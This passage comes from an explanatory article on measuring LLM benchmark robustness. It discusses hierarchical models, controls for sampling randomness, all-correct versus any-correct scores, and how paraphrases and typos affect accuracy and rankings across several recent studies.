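Mean accuracy needs a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the sets and the benchmark together. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use, each set has its own chance of a right answer, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy *θ*. A second number, *d*, controls how tightly these chances gather around *θ*, and the correlation within a set is 1/(1 + *d*). The program tries many combinations of *θ* and *d*, weights each by how well it explains the number of right answers in every set, and computes the interval for *θ* from the weighted results. This was the only method in their clustered simulations with the right coverage at every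 sample size. The data came from the same model, which favours this method, but when they varied the true accuracies, their Bayesian methods still generally did no worse than the standard ones.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also proposes a hierarchical model, with prompts grouped by their embeddings (numerical representations of text). Set-based tests can skip the grouping step because they already record which variants belong together.

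The correlation can also be estimated from other data. Qiu estimated it from a pilot of 15 GSM8K questions and widened the naive intervals by the square root of the design effect. In the designs with several problems per template, 93% to 98% of the widened intervals contained the true score. The method failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Only 76% of the widened intervals for pass@16 contained the true score in the 10 × 10 design, so the correction should be checked before it is applied to other scores.

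Qiu also made a mistake in the first analysis, which separated the pilot from the test by template, so most of the pilot's original questions turned up in the test at another difficulty level. All versions of an original have to go on the same side of such a split.

### Separating wording from run-to-run randomness

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Even if wording makes no difference, a model with a 90% chance of answering any version of any question correctly gets all five versions right in only 59% of sets. As a control, an evaluator can send the unchanged original five times and score those runs as a set. If that also gives 59%, the results from the variants are no evidence that wording matters.

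*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The benchmark has 100 brainteasers that people should find easy, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an office across the street. Each question has one English wording, and the benchmark reports both accuracy and the share of questions that a model got right in every run. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300 answers, which fits three runs. The last column, calculated from those totals, gives the smallest possible number of questions that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others.

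| Model | Accuracy | Right in every run | Questions with mixed answers, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 19 |
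| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 24 |

The gaps range from 6 to 16 points even though no variants were used. If a researcher had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 three paraphrases of each question and seen the score drop from 74% to 58%, sensitivity to wording would have seemed the obvious explanation.

The number of runs has to be clear, because extra runs lower this score just as extra versions lower an all-correct score. The control therefore needs as many runs as the set has versions.

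*BrainBench* also plots the gap between the two scores as an error bar, but this gap measures how consistent the answers are, not how much the score might change with other questions. The published totals imply a clustered standard error of 3.4 to 3.7 points for the top score. Treating the 300 answers as independent would give 2.3 points.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes the repeated-original control. Its yes/no questions give a shuffled list of who is next to whom and ask whether one person stands in front of another. The reworded version rephrases some statements, changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", for example.

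| Model | Answers differ after rewording | Answers differ on the identical prompt | Second figure as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 3.6% | 30% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 14.3% | 6.3% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.5% | 16.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 32.9% | 24.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | 27.9% | 22.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 42.7% | 35.2% | 82% |

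GPT-5-mini looks almost three times as sensitive to rewording as GPT-4.1 without the control, but with it the excess is about 8 points for both models. The paper acknowledges that the excess is only a rough measure of the wording effect, because a model's answers may be more random on the reworded prompt than on the original. Repeating both prompts would show whether they are.

Randomness can also hide the effect of wording. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to identical prompts 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%, and gave the same answer to reworded prompts 73.3% of the time, up from 57.3%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points, even though the model became more consistent on both kinds of prompt.

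Researchers can run every wording several times and average the results to reduce the effect of randomness. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) checks whether a model's reports for a statement and for its opposite are consistent. For a Llama model given evidence, the average discrepancy was 0.184 between single draws and 0.168 between averages over repeated draws. Nearly all of the discrepancy therefore came from a consistent effect of the wording.

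Setting a model to choose its most probable output removes most of the randomness, and some of the studies in earlier sections did this. Miller advises against it unless that setting is the one of interest, because it changes the model's behaviour. It also may not make the score more precise. On a true/false question, it turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into a certain success and a 40% chance into a certain failure, whereas averaging repeated runs would estimate the original probabilities.

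A claim about one particular kind of edit needs a stricter control than repeated runs of the original. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice, using paraphrases that altered about as many words as the edits under test. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The same method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

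## What set scores show about recent language models

Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 989 from GSM8K, 511 from TruthfulQA and 152 from MATH-500. The newest models, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from April 2025. They had every model choose its most probable output, so if a model answered two paraphrases of a question differently, the wording was almost certainly the reason.

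### Steady averages and changing answers

Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points under paraphrase, and never by more than 7.3. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% on the original problems to 89.7% across all versions. Individual answers were much less stable. According to the paper's main results, GPT-4.1 had conflicting labels in 15.05% of its GSM8K sets, and the highest rate for any model was 47.55%.

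On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B got 16.9% of the originals right, and "correct" was also its most common label across the versions for 16.9% of questions. The totals matched because the gains and losses cancelled out. When scored by its most common label instead of its original answer, the model lost about 5.7% of the questions and gained another 5.7%.

A set can have conflicting labels even if none of its answers is right. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, graders labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B had conflicting labels in 47.2% of its SimpleQA sets but got at least one version right in only 2.4%, so in nearly all of the conflicting sets it answered some versions wrongly and did not answer the others. On the mathematics benchmarks, answers can differ while their labels match, because two different wrong numbers both count as incorrect. Within a GSM8K set, an average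 of 84.0% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers had the most common label, but only 66.7% gave the most common number.

### All-correct and any-correct scores

The appendix gives the scores at both extremes. Three of the 13 models show the range:

| Model | Benchmark | Original only | Mean accuracy | All-correct | Any-correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
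| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | SimpleQA | 4.2% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 94.2% | 88.9% | 67.9% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | SimpleQA | 3.5% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 77.8% | 71.4% | 39.3% | 91.4% |

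GPT-4.1 got 94% of the original GSM8K questions right but only 70% of the sets entirely right. About a quarter of the questions it solves in the original wording therefore have at least one paraphrase that it gets wrong. A GSM8K set has about nine versions, and if GPT-4.1's answers were independent, its mean accuracy would give an all-correct score of roughly 36%. The actual score is much higher because its errors fall mostly on the same questions.

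The paper's tables give conflicting GSM8K scores. GPT-4.1's all-correct score is 70.0% in one appendix table and 87.2% in another. The lower figure fits the other data better. Subtracting it from the any-correct score leaves 26.5% of sets with both right and wrong answers, which matches the conflict rates in the same table. The higher figure would leave only 9.3% of sets mixed. GPT-4.1's most common label would then cover at least 95.3% of its answers on average, but the paper reports 94.7%.

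If 70.0% is right, the conflict rate of 15.05% in the main results is too low, and the maximum, 47.55% for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, would be about 65%. The rate for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA also seems too low. The main results give it conflicting labels in 21.0% of sets, but the table above implies that at least 27.2% contain both a right answer and some other label. At the higher rates, the GSM8K paraphrases that annotators disputed could also have a larger effect, and could account for a good part of the 26.5%.

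### Does one right answer reveal hidden knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues treat the any-correct score as a measure of latent knowledge, which a model has but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a free-form answer is hard to guess, so one right answer in a set is strong evidence that the model has learned the fact. When asked for the capital of France, for example, even a model that guesses only cities has thousands to choose from.

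That argument assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks blindly from a vast list. Much of the time, it may have narrowed the answer down to a few candidates. If each wording gives it a 20% chance of choosing the right one, it will get at least one of nine versions right 87% of the time. This can happen even if the model always chooses its most probable output, because a new wording can change which of several close candidates it picks, much as a new random draw would. The model then has partial knowledge, rather than knowing the answer and failing to retrieve it.

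Lucky guesses matter more on some benchmarks than on others. On TruthfulQA, a model often has only two plausible answers to choose from, a common misconception and the truth. Weak models gained a lot there, with Llama 3 8B rising from 28.8% on the originals to 51.0% under the any-correct rule. SimpleQA asks for obscure names and dates that are harder to guess, so GPT-4.1's rise from 38.3% to 49.2% is better evidence that the model knew answers it failed to give on the originals. Grading errors also raise the score, because a set passes if even one wrong answer is marked correct. Sampling the same number of answers to the unchanged original would show how much of the rise comes from extra tries alone.

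Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden knowledge by telling a model to write paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more right answers, but most of them also attempted far more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 did better, gaining 2.4 points in right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, but this gain is a small part of the 11-point gap between its original and any-correct scores.

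### Splitting the variation between question and wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from the second half of 2025. It altered eight benchmarks with typing errors, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and line breaks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

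*Brittlebench* then splits the variation in a model's marks into two parts. Let *qᵢ* be the share of versions of question *i* that the model gets right, and let *p* be its mean accuracy. Since every mark is 0 or 1, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *qᵢ* across questions + average of *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)

The variance of *qᵢ* measures how much harder some questions are than others for this model. The average of *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*) measures changes within sets, and is zero if the model gets every question either always right or always wrong. In the ten-set example from earlier sections, the two add up to 0.199, with 0.118 from differences in difficulty and 0.081 from changes within sets, so the wording share is 41%.

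Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, which came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The two commercial models had less total variance, and wording accounted for more than a quarter of it. Romanou and colleagues point out that these shares are upper limits, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness.

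A high wording share does not necessarily mean that wording causes many errors. Suppose a model gets 98% of answers right and never makes more than one error in a set of ten. Its wording share is 92%, because hardly any question is consistently difficult for it. Romanou and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why wording accounts for most of the variation on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on GPQA's very hard questions. They suggest that many models now do about equally well on both, so the remaining variation mainly reflects sensitivity to form. That is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA small models may be guessing, and guesses also change easily with the wording.

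The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. Each figure below is the drop from accuracy on the clean benchmark to accuracy under the most damaging alteration of that type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
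| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The commercial models were mostly unaffected by stray characters but about as sensitive to word-level changes as the open models. Choosing the worst alteration of each type inflates the figures a little, since one of several noisy results will be low by chance. But the figures are differences between averages, so all-correct scores could fall further.

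Paraphrases did little harm to any model in the table except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may standardise a question's phrasing, making the question easier for other models. Paraphrase results from either study may therefore be weak evidence of how models handle the way people actually write.

### Word problems with new numbers and new stories

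In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on altered mathematics problems. Their 14 model settings included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025. They compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers, and with new versions that also change the story. One problem about the spread of a plague becomes a problem about the spread of a rumour, with the same calculation. Each model answered every problem at least five times.

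| Change to the GSM8K problem | Average drop, 14 settings | GPT-5, medium reasoning | GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | 1.2 points | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| New names and numbers | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| New story, same numbers | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| New story, names and numbers | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 9.7 |

Changing only the numbers lowers most of these models' scores only a little, so the results give only weak support to the idea that the models memorised GSM8K's answers. The larger drops for new stories are harder to interpret, because the researchers selected for difficulty by running each new version past three other models and discarding many of the versions on which all three agreed. The size of the drop depends partly on how strict this filter is. Under its strictest form, the average drop reaches about 28% on the benchmarks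 that combine new stories with other changes.

Two people checked every new version, but some ambiguity remains. In one published example, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets and ends up with 1% of her money as change. The intended reading is that she handed over $1,100 and got $11 back, but the answer is different if the baskets themselves cost $1,100. Rewriting can also remove an ambiguity. One original asks what a man earned in April without specifying how many weeks to count, and its variant states that there are four. A model that fails the original and passes the variant would improve its any-correct score only because the question was clearer.

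Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed only the numbers in arithmetic problems. A program turned each problem into a formula, picked new small numbers and calculated the new answer. For example, a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May might become one with 30 friends and a fifth as many. The researchers started from the GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had solved, and kept 732 variants.

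GPT-OSS solved 87.8% of the variants, DeepSeek-R1 70B solved 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B solved 74.2%. The paper reports all three results as drops from 100%, which is correct only for GPT-OSS. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 83% of the originals. Even if GPT-OSS had solved every original that DeepSeek-R1 did, DeepSeek-R1 would have solved only 88% of the originals that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems are typical of that group, DeepSeek-R1's drop is at most about 7 points, rather than the reported 19.

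When GPT-OSS solved the original problem, it also solved the altered version 87.8% of the time. Some of the remaining 12% may be due to faulty variants, since only automatic checks screened the program's output before the test, and those checks had already rejected most of the GSM8K candidates. GPT-OSS had little trouble with new numbers in simpler problems, solving 98.8% of the variants from MAWPS and all of those from MultiArith, two collections of shorter arithmetic questions.

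### Larger models and longer reasoning

Faghih and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning both improve consistency. Models that get more answers right also tend to get more complete sets right, however, so the question is whether their all-correct scores rise more than their accuracy would predict. The Qwen 3 models provide a good test, because each can answer directly or reason at length first. Their results on GSM8K were:

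| Model size | Mean accuracy, direct | All-correct, direct | Mean accuracy, reasoning | All-correct, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 58.3% | 22.2% | 78.4% | 45.9% |
| 1.7B | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.4% | 58.2% |
| 4B | 85.6% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 72.6% |
| 8B | 87.0% | 62.3% | 91.0% | 72.8% |
| 14B | 89.0% | 68.1% | 91.1% | 74.2% |
| 32B | 88.9% | 67.9% | 90.5% | 71.1% |

Mean accuracy and the all-correct score both rise with model size up to 14 billion parameters, and reasoning raises both at every size. But models with the same mean accuracy have nearly the same all-correct score, regardless of size or reasoning. With reasoning, the 1.7B model averages 85.4% and gets 58.2% of sets entirely right, almost the same as the 4B model without reasoning. GPT-4o averages 89.2% and gets 68.8% of sets entirely right, which matches the 14B model without reasoning. On this benchmark, size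 and reasoning seem to narrow the gap between the two scores only by raising mean accuracy.

The strongest models also seem to reach a limit. With reasoning, the four largest average about 91% over all versions, compared with 95% to 96% on the originals. Faulty paraphrases would lower all four models' scores by a similar amount, so they may explain part of the remaining gap.

On TruthfulQA, reasoning may have made answers more consistent across versions of a question, apart from any gain in mean accuracy. Qwen3-14B with reasoning and GPT-4.1 had similar mean accuracy (74.3% and 73.7%), but Qwen's all-correct score was 64.8%, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4.1. However, the Qwen result covers 293 of the original 511 questions and the GPT-4.1 result covers 405, so the Qwen questions may have been easier to answer consistently. Reasoning can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact the model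 doesn't know, and on SimpleQA it made four of the six Qwen models less stable, as measured by how often the label for the original question differed from the most common label.

Reasoning has a similarly limited benefit in newer models. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average accuracy loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In the *GSM-SEM* tests with new stories, names and numbers, raising GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to medium reduced its accuracy drop from 8.7 to 7.6 points, while GPT-5.1's drop grew from 11.3 to 11.8. These figures are averages, so they don't show how many more sets a model would answer entirely correctly with reasoning.

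*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) claims that larger models are less stable. The study tested seven open models as "reasoning agents", here meaning systems that turn a written problem into a worked solution. They were given 19 science and mathematics problems in eight forms, such as with the facts reordered or set in a business context. Qwen3-30B was the most stable, with 79.6% of its results unchanged, compared with 69.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

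The study turns each solution and a reference solution into embeddings, and counts a result as unchanged if the similarity between them moves by less than 0.05. An unchanged result can therefore be incorrect, and a wrong number in an otherwise identical solution might barely affect the similarity. Qwen3-30B's solutions were also less similar to the references than those of Qwen3-235B or either Hermes model, so it may have been consistently poor. One of the eight forms is the original problem, and another adds contrasting scenarios that the researchers say do not strictly preserve the meaning. The size trend reverses for the Hermes models, with 50.7% of results unchanged at 70 billion parameters and 67.1% at 405 billion. The study used only 19 problems, so these results are not good evidence about the effect of model size.

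### Why studies disagree about rankings

Someone choosing between models may care more about their ranking than their exact scores. Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that paraphrasing lowered scores significantly but left rankings largely intact. Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks Are Targets*, found that small changes such as reordering the answer options on MMLU could move a model by up to eight places.

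Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies count changes. The 63% includes any change of order, even a swap between two neighbouring models. *Brittlebench* also reports rank correlations, which equal 1 when the order stays the same. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words changed the order only slightly, with average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples and 0.95 to 0.96 when it did. Adding quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67 without worked examples, about the same as if the top model fell to fourth place.

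The TruthfulQA scores from Faghih and colleagues can be used to claim either that the ranking changes or that it stays nearly the same. Ranking the 13 models by mean accuracy over all versions, instead of accuracy on the originals, swaps only the two Llama models, and the correlation between the two orders is 0.99. Ranking by all-correct score also swaps just one pair, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-8B, although every model scores lower under this stricter rule.

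Whether model rankings change also depends on the kind of alteration. When every question has its own paraphrases, a wording that hurts a model on one question may help it on the next, and over hundreds of questions these effects largely cancel. Quotation marks around every prompt, or a new instruction for the whole benchmark, affect all the questions in the same way, so a model that performs badly under the change loses points throughout. In *Brittlebench*, stray characters lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points but the smaller Qwen3-4B's by only 7.2, a difference easily large enough to reverse their order. This may also explain why Mizrahi and colleagues found different top models when they changed the instructions, while studies that paraphrase individual questions tend to find stable rankings.

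On the GSM8K originals, the top five of the 13 models scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. GPT-4.1 tied for last among these five but came first on mean accuracy over all versions, where they scored between 88.9% and 89.7%. Each original score is based on fewer than 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so neither ranking of these five models means much. Llama 3 8B, at 77.8%, was clearly behind all of them.
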